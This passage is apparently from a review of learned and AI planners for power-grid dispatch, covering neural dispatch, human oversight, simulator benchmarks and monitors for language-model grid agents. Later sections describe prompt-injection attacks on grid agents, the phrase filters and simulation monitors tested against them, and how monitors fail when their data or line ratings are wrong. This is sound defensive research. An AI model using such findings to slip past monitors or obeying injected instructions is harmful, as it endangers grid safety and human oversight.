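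### Learned approximations of dispatch

A conventional solver takes a few seconds to compute one economic dispatch, which is fast enough for a five-minute cycle. But Chen and colleagues estimate that assessing a grid's risk in real time could require hundreds of thousands of dispatches within seconds. They and others therefore train neural networks to imitate the solver, and add mathematical steps that restore some of its guarantees.

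In Chen and colleagues' method, the neural network proposes an output within each generator's limits, and a repair step then balances supply and demand. If supply is too low, the repair raises every generator's output by the same fraction of its unused capacity. Suppose the network in the two-line example proposes 130 MW from A and 30 MW from B, which is 20 MW too little. The unused capacities are 70 and 120 MW, so each generator's output rises by 20/190 of its unused capacity, to 137.4 MW from A and 42.6 MW from B. Supply now matches demand, but the repair has pushed the transfer over the 130 MW limit, which the original proposal met.

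A further step guarantees enough reserve capacity whenever any dispatch could provide it. The method penalizes line-limit violations but doesn't guarantee to prevent them, and its model leaves out ramp and N-1 limits. On grids with 300 to 30,000 buses, the best version's average cost, including penalties, was 0.2% to 1.7% above the optimum. For the largest grid, it produced a batch of 256 dispatches in about 12 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while a solver took 4.6 seconds for a single dispatch on one CPU thread.

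The neural network has to train with the repair step in place. On a grid with 13,659 buses, Chen and colleagues added the repair step to an ordinary network only after training. That network's dispatches balanced supply and demand but cost 20.6% more than the optimum on average. Dispatches from the network that trained with the repair step cost 0.2% more.

#### Worst cases

Good average performance can hide dangerous mistakes. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) developed a way to find a neural network's worst mistake. Each unit in their networks outputs the larger of zero and its input. By adding a yes-or-no variable for each unit, they could write the whole network as linear constraints. An optimisation program then searched a continuous range of demands for the one that caused the largest violation.

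On a grid with 118 buses, the worst line overload in 100,000 sampled cases was 15.6 MW, but the true worst case was 510.8 MW. Across seven grids, the true worst violations were on average 6.7 times as large as the worst in the samples. The method also proved that, on a grid with 57 buses, no demand in the range could make the network overload a line.

The worst cases were at the edges of the training range. When Venzke and colleagues kept demand away from both edges by 8% of each customer's maximum, the worst cases on three grids fell by more than 80%. An operator could get this benefit by training the network on a wider range of demand than it will face in use, but the guarantee would still apply only within the range the operator had checked.

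In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) penalized worst-case violations during training and used the full equations for alternating current. On grids of 57 to 793 buses, they greatly reduced the worst violations and certified a limit on how far each operating constraint could be violated, but only a limit of zero rules violations out. Their networks that predict voltages are easier to verify than those that predict generator outputs, but the predicted voltages may correspond to a slightly different demand from the real one. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the system, whereas a solver would balance the system exactly.

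#### A solver in reserve

Klamkin and colleagues keep a conventional solver available for difficult cases. One neural network proposes a dispatch, another proposes dual values, and repair steps make both valid. The program accepts the dispatch if the duality gap between them is within a limit the user sets. Otherwise, the solver calculates the dispatch exactly. This resembles the Simplex architecture, with a limit on excess cost instead of a recoverable region.

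This guards against rare failures without requiring anyone to analyse the neural networks in advance. With a permitted gap of 2%, the combined system processed a batch of 240,000 dispatches on a 9,241-bus grid over 1,000 times as fast as the solver alone. It was up to 925 times as fast with a 1% gap and up to 82 times as fast with a 0.5% gap.

The guarantee covers power balance, generator limits and total cost, including penalties. Line limits are still soft. On a dispatch costing $1 million an hour, a 2% gap allows $20,000 of extra cost, which could include about 13 MW of overload at a penalty of $1,500 per megawatt. The model omits ramp and N-1 limits. Even so, this hybrid fits the second position better than Chen and colleagues' method, because a readable calculation decides whether to accept each proposal.

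*Loop-OPF* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee for the linear model. Its neural network refines an answer repeatedly, and if the answers converge, the final one is provably the cheapest dispatch. An operator would still need a solver for cases in which the answers don't converge.

#### Enforcing every limit

A repair step can also enforce line and N-1 limits, but it usually reduces speed. One method surveyed in *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) repairs N-1 dispatches by solving a linear program, which brings back some of the computation that the neural network was meant to avoid.

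*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) uses a simpler repair. It starts from a dispatch known to satisfy every limit and moves as far as it can towards the neural network's proposal. In the two-line example, suppose the safe starting point is a transfer of 100 MW and the neural network proposes 140. The repair tests the midpoint, 120, and then 130, which are both allowed, and then 135, which isn't. It keeps halving the interval and settles at 130. For local distribution grids, whose equations are non-convex, the hard part is finding a safe starting point quickly. The paper solves this by constructing a simpler, convex region that lies entirely within the limits.

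Engineers are beginning to try related combinations in settings closer to a control room. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing tools that combine learned models with explicit knowledge of grid physics, according to the trade site AZoM. The tools would help operators decide, for example, where to shut off power during a wildfire.

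## The case for keeping learned planners advisory

People can inspect a symbolic planner's objective, but somebody still has to notice when it doesn't suit the situation. The third camp gives that job to the control-room operator, who decides whether to act on a learned planner's forecasts, warnings and recommendations.

### Who holds the position, and what they recommend

A November 2024 NERC white paper takes this view, giving the operator the final input on AI-generated actions. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, calls testing, validation and human oversight crucial. ERCOT sees promise in large language models as supporting tools under expert oversight, but thinks their probabilistic outputs make them less reliable in critical applications.

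CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, gave more detailed advice in December 2025. Their voluntary guidance, issued with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in this setting, because it may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can give operators plausible but false information.

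The guidance sorts uses of AI by their distance from the equipment:

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Provide data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Models detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
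| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents improve workflows and analyse exported data |

The agencies generally want infrastructure owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. They still allow some learned control, since a model that balances loads at level 1 acts on equipment, but such models are small and have narrow tasks. Grid dispatch is closest to level 3, where models only make recommendations.

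They also want owners to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. For example, a grid operator might go back to ordinary dispatch software if a learned planner's proposals began failing simulation checks more often. A Simplex monitor similarly switches to a backup, but it reacts to a single dangerous command, while these thresholds can also catch a slow decline in accuracy.

Owners should also keep a record of a known good state, so that staff can tell when the system has drifted and needs restoring from a backup. Where AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies recommend requiring a person to step in at certain points. A safety threshold, an independent sensor reading or a change in the system's state could trigger this intervention.

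The agencies also recommend favoring designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in, which makes it harder for an advisory planner to gain control by accident. A planner connected this way cannot send a command to a generator, whatever it computes and even if someone has tampered with it. It can still cause harm by giving an operator bad advice.

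### Context and responsibility

The main argument for human control is that operators know things that nobody has put into a model. In the two-line example, suppose a learned planner proposes sending 130 MW from A to B, which the shield allows. A repair crew has just reported a badly worn connector on one of the lines, and no sensor measures wear. The operator can hold the transfer at 110 MW until the crew replaces the connector, at an extra cost of $600 an hour. A monitor or a symbolic planner could do the same only if a designer had anticipated worn connectors or somebody entered a new limit in time.

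This works best when operators can tell what the planner has left out. They can read a symbolic planner's list of constraints and see that it contains nothing about connectors. With a neural network, they may not know whether a low transfer already accounts for a problem on the line or whether they should reduce it further. Tools that explain a model's decisions might help, but CISA and ASD's ACSC consider it an open question whether they are good enough for operational technology.

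The other argument is that the agencies hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and a person can hardly answer for a decision they had no chance to understand or change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for meaningful control. "Tracking" means that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons. "Tracing" means that somebody can follow the behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. An operator who approves every proposal without reading it meets neither condition, even if the log records the operator's name.

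European law will soon require some of this. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override them and staying aware of the temptation to rely on them too much. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, including electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A learned system that protects lines from overload is more likely to count as a safety component than a planner that only lowers the cost of dispatch, which might not count.

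### Whether people catch bad advice

Human review protects the grid only if reviewers notice mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and task monitoring have found that it leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Both conditions could easily arise on a busy shift with a planner that is usually right.

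Training may make people less likely to follow incorrect AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. On a grid, that would waste much of the planner's value.

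Even low miss rates add up when a planner makes many proposals. One that makes a proposal every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year. If one in a thousand were dangerous, reviewers who missed 9% of those would carry out about nine dangerous proposals a year, and reviewers who missed 3.9% would carry out about four. Grid operators may do better or worse than either group, but this kind of review reduces errors without ruling any out, whereas a shield rules out every violation that its world model covers.

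Operators also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. In the same illustration, an operator who reviewed every proposal on a 12-hour shift would see 144 and meet a dangerous one about every seventh shift. After six shifts of sound advice, the operator could easily start approving proposals out of habit.

The experiment with the cadets tested only whether people accepted bad advice, not whether they noticed missing advice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that missing advice is a particular danger with current AI. A model given a narrow task may leave out a hazard it would otherwise have reported, and a person who trusts the model will have difficulty noticing the omission. For example, a planner that recommends ways to relieve one overloaded line might not mention that voltage is falling elsewhere.

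*Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in industrial control rooms, where operators spend long periods watching automated systems, lose track of the state of the plant, and then become essential when an alarm sounds. Leaving the final decision to operators helps to some extent, because those who decide every day stay in practice, but they get little practice if they only click "approve".

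Defenders of the advisory position reply that much depends on how the advice is presented. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues favour tools that show several options with the evidence for and against each, so that an operator has to compare them instead of just accepting or rejecting a single answer. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. But these measures take time, and people are most likely to skip them when they are busiest.

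### Experiments in control rooms

Studies of AI advice in control rooms are mostly small but encouraging. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 47 participants in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some of them had a support system that combined an expert-built probabilistic model for detecting faults with a reinforcement learning component that helped recommend specific settings. The results suggested that these participants perceived a lower workload and were more aware of the situation than the others.

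Abbas and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear plant operators used a support system to identify the right procedure for an abnormal situation. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%.

Simpler help that involves no learned planner can also improve people's decisions. In the same kind of simulated formaldehyde plant, Amazu and colleagues compared 22 people who had an ordinary alarm system with 23 whose system filtered out less important alarms. Most participants in the wider study were chemical engineering students. The two groups had similar error rates in two scenarios with few alarms. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms, and the group with filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors.

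The study closest to grid dispatch took place in a working control room. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, looks up to 24 hours ahead for overloaded lines and suggests a range of strategies for relieving them by switching connections at substations. The operator chooses one and arranges the switching by telephone. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the tool showed that even simple strategies of this kind could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%.

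Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who used it, as part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic control. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks. Four needed no help at all, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often, but nobody failed a task. Three operators then used the tool freely and rated it:

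| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

These scores show that experienced operators find the tool easy to use. They provide little evidence about automation bias, because the test included no poor advice. The researchers chose two of the three operators in the second part for their excellent results in the first, and acknowledge that a more stressful situation might give different results. They also saw operators sometimes skip the last step, looking at the exact switching actions, because the operators already knew them. That could be expertise or the start of habitual approval, and only a test with some bad suggestions could distinguish the two.

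GridOptions is also weak evidence about learned planners because it is closer to a symbolic planner. It generates suggestions with an optimisation method that searches for varied solutions to several objectives at once.

### When there is no time for review

Nobody can approve individual commands from load frequency control, which acts every four seconds, or from relays, which can act in half a second. Even ordinary dispatch is too fast for full review. ERCOT manages about 1,250 generating units, so an operator who checked every unit's target in each five-minute round would have about a quarter of a second per target.

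*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "on the loop", who watch and step in when something looks wrong. Only the second arrangement is realistic for five-minute dispatch on a large grid, and under it the planner's commands take effect unless somebody objects. A strictly advisory role suits slower decisions, such as which plants to start tomorrow or which line to switch out this afternoon.

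Review can also reduce the safety margin. In the two-line example, the shield allows a transfer of 130 MW because the generators start shifting production as soon as a line fails. If an operator needs one five-minute step to approve the first shift, the remaining line carries 130 MW for two steps, then 120, and still carries 110 MW when its emergency limit expires. Staying safe with that delay requires limiting the transfer before the failure to 120 MW, which costs $300 an hour more.

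Operators can avoid this drawback by approving a response before the failure. They might agree in the morning that, if either line fails, the generators will shift 10 MW per step without further instruction. The automatic response is then fixed and simple, and people have had time to examine it.

Grid operators already work largely this way. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) notes that operators anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance. It also presents an assistant that uses a neural network to guide a search for ways to relieve overloads. The assistant recommends actions in less than a second and shows the likely outcome of each, but leaves the decision to the operator. Advice that fast leaves operators almost all the available time to make a judgement, though after an unexpected failure that may still be too little.

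### Advice and action in today's control rooms

Most of the AI tools that grid organisations describe in 2026 advise people or are still in development. ERCOT's forecasting and price-checking tools inform staff but do not dispatch power stations. In *The Volta programme*, NESO, Britain's national system operator, sets out plans to bring AI into its control room. The central project, the Grand Optimiser, aims to improve the control room's instructions to power stations, wind farms and batteries. NESO is developing it with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab. The planned results are an overall design, a system architecture, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface, so the AI does not yet advise or act. NESO has a separate verification and validation project with the Smith Institute.

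Two tools from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, are further along. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents one of them, aLLarMa, which lets control-room staff ask questions about alarms in plain English. The design keeps the operational data separate from the language model that explains the results. A recent update added basic suggested actions, so the tool now gives advice as well as explaining alarms.

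The other tool, Raphson, works more independently. An engineer describes a study and approves its scope, and a group of AI agents then runs the simulations, fixes basic problems and writes a report. The agents act only on models of the grid, but a faulty study could still affect the real grid, for example if an engineer relied on it when setting a relay.

In April 2026, the German research organisation Fraunhofer presented GridCompanion, an assistant that helps control-room staff with analysis but does not intervene in grid operations (VDE, 2026).

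Some developers see advice as a step towards more automation. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's summary of AI4REALNET, lists three levels of control that the project is preparing for: full human control, humans and AI learning together, and full control by trustworthy AI. ERCOT expects AI-driven automation to improve real-time control and reduce manual errors. Abbas and colleagues propose a system that would, with the operator's approval, take over a plant's recovery when it predicted that the operator was likely to fail. The operator would then have to decide whether to approve the takeover when, by the system's estimate, their judgement was least reliable.

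## How monitored learned planners have performed on simulated grids

The evidence about learned planners that act without approval comes mainly from simulators, because most AI tools in today's control rooms only advise. A simulated grid can collapse thousands of times without harming anyone, and researchers can run the same day with and without a monitor.

### Grid2Op and the competitions

Much of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the French transmission grid operator. It models line limits, how fast generators can change output, maintenance and unexpected line failures. A planner can respond to an overload by changing generator outputs, which costs money, or by switching connections inside a substation, which redirects power to other lines at almost no cost. But the number of switching options grows very quickly. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues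 (2025) count 55 possible actions at a substation with four lines, two generators and one load, and more than 65,000 configurations at some substations on larger grids.

From 2019 to 2023, a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network used Grid2Op to test how long planners could keep a grid running. Early winners left the grid alone until a line approached its limit, then simulated a few promising actions before choosing one. The 2022 winner used a neural network to guide a search, as does the congestion assistant in the previous section. Programs that used expert rules or brute-force search instead of reinforcement learning also took several top-three places.

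*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports some of the newest results on the 14-bus grid from the first competition. Each run could last up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks of simulated time.

| Planner | Average steps survived |
|---|---|
| DQN | 89 |
| Doing nothing | 847 |
| PPO, changing generator outputs | 1,670 |
| PPO, switching connections | 3,250 |
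| PPO, switching, with a staged training programme | 4,130 |
| PPO, switching, with a tuned reward and hand-written rules | 7,403 |
| Search with a detailed reward | 7,486 |
| Search with a simple survival reward | 7,937 |

DQN did much worse than doing nothing. The planner that changed generator outputs, the one closest to dispatch, lasted about a fifth of the four weeks. The best planner survived 98.4% of the steps. Its reward was one point for each step the grid kept running. When a line came close to its limit, the planner simulated up to 250 continuations and chose the action that kept the grid running longest. Another version of the search, with a reward that combined several aims, averaged only 4,484 steps.

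A search with no learned guidance still reached 7,220 steps. Zetto and colleagues suggest that search and physical rules may contribute more to intelligent grid control than the learned policy does. Marchesini and colleagues found that two simple rules from operators' practice, reconnecting lines and staying idle when nothing is wrong, greatly improved every learning algorithm they tested. These results give some support to the second camp, because a symbolic planner works by searching an explicit model.

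Survival is a weak measure of safety because a line can exceed its limit for a while without ending the run. A run in Grid2Op ends when the grid can no longer supply all the demand or splits into separate parts, so a high score doesn't show that a planner respected the limits. The best planner also fell an average of 127 steps short of four weeks, so some of its runs ended in a collapse.

### A monitor under line outages

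Malik tested a learned planner with and without a monitor. The planner learned on a 14-bus grid using PPO, and each test run lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. Across 30 runs without any outage, the planner alone survived an average of 164.3 steps with a peak loading ratio of 0.92. With the monitor, it survived an average of 187.6 steps with a peak of 0.89.

The next tests forced a line out of service. They also included a hierarchical planner, which chooses from a short list of switching goals and leaves the checking and execution to a lower layer. Each figure is an average over 20 runs:

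| Version | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak loading ratio | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Planner with monitor | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical planner with monitor | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Hierarchical planner with barrier-style filter | 200.0 | 0.83 | 0 |

The monitor tripled the ordinary planner's survival time but did not keep the lines within their limit. Their load peaked at 1.14, or 14% over the limit, even though the monitor intervened in about one step in seven. The hierarchical planner, with the same kind of monitor, stayed well below the limit. In this test, whether the grid stayed within its limits depended on the planner, whereas the first camp holds that a sound monitor makes the system safe regardless of the planner.

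The fallback probably explains the failure. The main text describes a search for the smallest correction that passes the test, but according to the appendix, the monitor replaces every rejected action with doing nothing. Doing nothing can't stop rising demand from overloading a line, as the two-line example showed. The monitor allowed only actions with a predicted loading ratio of 0.98 or less, so the overloads most likely built up while the fallback was in use, or when demand changed in ways the monitor's one-step simulation didn't predict.

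The planner could also take only two kinds of action, according to the appendix: doing nothing or disconnecting a single line. Disconnecting a line can relieve an overload elsewhere by rerouting power, but it further reduces the capacity of a grid that has just lost one line. The planner could not change any generator's output, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about dispatch.

Lasting 200 steps is also not a demanding test. In Zetto and colleagues' experiments on a similar 14-bus grid, doing nothing kept the grid running for an average of 847 steps. Those runs did not begin with a forced outage, but Malik doesn't report how long doing nothing would have kept the grid running after one, so it's unclear how much of the hierarchical planner's success came from good decisions rather than from leaving the grid alone.

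Malik then moved the planners to a larger grid without retraining them. Every version survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary planner with no monitor. The ordinary planner's average peak loading ratio was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full system, which intervened 12.4 times per run. The hierarchical planner without a monitor had a peak of 0.98, so the hierarchy alone increased peak loading on this grid. The averages cover only five runs by default, so the 0.01 difference between the ordinary planner and the full system could easily be chance.

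The write-up also contradicts itself. Malik says the larger grid has 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, which is too few lines to connect that many buses. The version with a monitor but no hierarchy uses the trained planner in one description and random actions in another. The text also still contains an instruction to insert the charts. Because the study has a single author and such small samples, it only justifies testing monitors more carefully.

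### What a run without failures establishes

All 20 of the hierarchical planner's runs with an outage lasted to the end. To see how much that proves, suppose that each run independently has a probability *p* of failing. The probability that *n* runs all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 runs, this is still 5% when *p* is about 14%. So 20 successes are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a planner that fails one time in seven. For larger samples, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3/*n*:

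| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A year contains about 525 stretches of 200 five-minute steps, so it would take almost 1,600 runs of that length without a failure to show by testing alone that a planner would fail less than once a year on average. This holds only if the test conditions occur in the same proportions as real ones, and blackouts tend to follow unusual combinations of events.

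A proof has no such sampling error because it covers every run that meets its assumptions, however rare. It does not cover runs that break those assumptions. Tests are still useful because they can reveal programming errors and unrealistic assumptions.

### Penalties and averages

Most learned planners for grids have not been proven safe. Their designers instead discourage safety violations during training. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), there are more publications on safe reinforcement learning for economic dispatch than for any other power system application. However, "safe" has several meanings in this literature.

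In one common formulation, the planner must keep its expected total violations below a threshold. Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, considers this suitable where an occasional breach is acceptable, as with a limit on battery wear. It is a poor substitute for a line limit, because a planner allowed to overload lines in an average of 1% of steps could leave a line overloaded for a whole day every 100 days. Marchesini and colleagues note that limits that apply at every moment describe grid safety better, but that average limits are often easier to build into existing learning algorithms.

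A simpler method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation. Most existing methods for voltage control do this, according to *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026). If the penalty is too small, the planner gets a higher reward by breaking a limit than by respecting it, as with the penalty prices in dispatch software. A very large penalty can keep the planner from ever exploring the cheaper dispatches near the limit.

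Even a problem that starts with hard limits can end up with weighted penalties. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) begins with limits on current and voltage that apply at every step. The method then relaxes them, and the planner minimises operating cost plus a weighted measure of voltage violations and overloads. A large enough saving can therefore outweigh a violation, whatever the weight.

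*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to real dispatch. The planner decides which of 54 generators to run on a 118-bus grid, and how much each should produce, in half-hour steps over a day. The benchmark records line overloads and reserve shortfalls separately from cost, so violations are visible even when a planner's overall score is good.

### Dispatch with a proved safety layer

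In *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022) enforced a hard limit instead. They simulated a single household with solar panels, two batteries and a connection to the main grid. Each minute, a learned planner sets how much the batteries charge or discharge and how much power the household buys or sells. The safety property is that the household can supply itself for an hour if it loses its grid connection at any moment.

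This is a small version of the N-1 rule. If the household will use 3 kW more than its panels produce for the next hour, the batteries must together hold about 3.8 kWh now to cover the shortfall, the energy lost in discharging and the minimum charge that must stay in each battery.

The safety layer computes the safe region in the same backward direction as a shield:

1. It starts at the end of the hour with every charge level that is within the batteries' limits.
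2. It finds the charge levels one minute earlier from which the household could reach one of these while supplying itself, and discards any outside the limits.
3. It repeats this for all 60 minutes. The remaining charge levels are safe to start from.

Because charge is continuous, the layer represents sets of charge levels as constrained zonotopes, geometric shapes for which computation grows only polynomially with the number of batteries. It then solves a small optimisation problem to replace an unsafe command with the nearest command that leads to a safe charge level. This took at most 0.23 seconds, fast enough for decisions made once a minute.

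Eichelbeck and colleagues compared three versions over 50 simulated days with real measurements of demand and solar output:

| Version | Largest shortfall in stored energy | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with the full safety layer | 0.00000006 kWh | 122.69 |
| Trained with the full layer, run without the one-hour rule | 0.40 kWh | 121.39 |
| Trained with only a penalty for breaking the one-hour rule | 0.67 kWh | 114.34 |

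The tiny shortfall in the first row comes from rounding in the optimisation program. The guarantee comes from the backward calculation, and the 50-day test checks that the software carries out that calculation correctly. The monitored planner cost about 7% more than the penalty-trained version, which saved money partly by keeping less energy in reserve than the rule requires.

The second row bears on whether designers can remove a monitor once the planner has learned to act safely. This planner was trained behind the full safety layer, but it soon broke the one-hour rule when that rule was no longer enforced. A likely reason, given in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025), is that training does little to teach a neural network to avoid mistakes that something else always corrects. The paper proposes gradually reducing the corrections during training until the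 network needs none. This saves computing time, but the final system relies on what the network has learned and no longer has a hard guarantee.

The proof assumes that demand and solar output stay within known bounds of their forecasts, and it leaves out reactive power and losses in the wires. It also covers only one household, so it doesn't address overloaded transmission lines. The microgrid experiments with a backup controller, described earlier, used more detailed physics but checked voltage rather than dispatch. Together, these studies show that proved monitors work on small systems, but not that anyone can compute the safe region for a national grid.

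### Language-model agents with solver tools

Since 2025, researchers have also connected language models to grid simulators. Language models are poorly suited to calculating power flows, so they pass the calculations to ordinary solvers. The model decides which calculation to run, writes the solver's input, reads the output and chooses the next step.

*VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) tested several models on 150 multiple-choice questions that required finding an optimal power flow. The models answered 42.7% to 49.3% correctly without tools and 97.3% to 100% with a solver. The solver worked correctly, and the remaining errors occurred when models misinterpreted results during long chains of reasoning.

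*GridMind* (2025) applies this division of work to N-1 analysis. Its agent runs a power-flow program for each possible failure and ranks the failures by how badly they strain the grid. The agent's instructions forbid it to invent solver results, and every number in its answers has to come from a tool.

Agents can also fix problems. In an example from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent disconnects a line to simulate a failure and finds that the voltage at two buses is too high. It lowers the generator settings, reruns the power flow and confirms that no violations remain. This resembles a monitor's work, but nothing forces the agent to run the final check or act on its result.

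An agent's own report is therefore weak evidence that its solution works, so *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden evaluator. The agent receives a grid, a set of tools and a limited number of checks, then submits a report. The evaluator recalculates whether the proposed solution is physically valid, without relying on the agent's account.

### Written rules for agents

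*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a general way to enforce rules on language-model agents. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a predefined action or tell the language model to reconsider. For example, a rule for a bank assistant is triggered before a transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule for grid dispatch could be triggered before each command, check whether a simulation predicts an overload and, if so, substitute a safe command.

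Wang and colleagues tested the rules on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive a car, but not on a grid. The checks took only milliseconds. People wrote the first set of rules, and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, wrote the second:

| Agent | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions | Caught 87.26% of risky code |
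| Household robot | Prevented every hazardous task | Caught 70.96% of risky tasks |
| Car | Obeyed the law in all 8 scenarios | Obeyed the law in 5 of 8 |

Without rules, the robot completed 78.57% of the tasks that would break something and 28.57% of those that could start a fire. With the rules, it completed none of either, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. However, people wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test. The rules that o1 wrote after seeing a few examples are a better guide to unexpected hazards, and they missed nearly three in ten risky tasks.

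These rules also vary in how much they can guarantee. Stopping an agent before it pours water on a laptop reliably prevents that accident, while telling the language model to reconsider prevents it only if the model then makes a better choice. On a grid, as in Malik's experiment, stopping the agent does not relieve an overload that already exists.

### Monitors for language-model grid agents

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) restricts the agent to typed commands for a few kinds of action, such as opening a line, changing a generator's output or disconnecting some customers. A monitor simulates each proposal on a copy of the grid and checks that no part becomes isolated, that lines and generators stay within their limits, and that the loss of supply does not exceed a set amount. If the proposal fails, the monitor leaves the grid unchanged and alerts a person.

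The tests compared this monitor with simpler defences against malicious instructions hidden in an agent's documents. The proposals came from a random stand-in for a language model, which Rafy had set to choose an unsafe action about 84% of the time:

| Defence | Unsafe actions carried out in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Checking the format of commands | 421 |
| Filtering suspicious phrases | 210 |
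| Simulating the effects | 0 |

Format checks caught none of the dangerous commands because all of them were correctly formatted. The phrase filter caught only obvious attacks. Simulating each command's effects worked equally well against every attack because the monitor does not use the text that led to the command.

Rafy also proves that no released command takes the grid outside the encoded limits if every command passes through the monitor, the equipment carries out only released commands and the simulation predicts the next state exactly. In the 500 trials, the third condition held automatically, because the experiment used the monitor's own simulation to decide which actions were unsafe. The count of zero in those trials therefore shows only that the program follows its rule, and whether the rule keeps a real grid safe remains untested. When the real line ratings were 20% lower than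 those in the simulation, the monitor accepted 30.09% of unsafe actions. The proof also covers only a single step, and the two-line example showed how a grid can pass a check and still have no safe action later.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured how often such a monitor errs when it is working normally. In a simulated local network with 26 solar installations, operators received requests to let some installations export more power. The monitor had to reject any request that would raise the voltage more than 5% above its standard level. With correct data, it approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones. In none of the unsafe cases it approved did the voltage exceed the limit by more than 0.5%.

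With a safety margin of 0.5%, the monitor rejected 51% of the safe requests, and with a margin of 1%, it rejected all of them. Xia had chosen requests close to the limit, so a margin would block a smaller share of safe requests in ordinary operation. But operators who want to make full use of a grid often work close to its limits.

A monitor offers little protection if it relies on the same wrong data as the agent, so Xia added a stricter version with independent readings from customers' meters. It rejected 22% of the safe requests when the data were correct. Xia then tested it with three current language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Some test cases contained falsified measurements or errors in the network's records.

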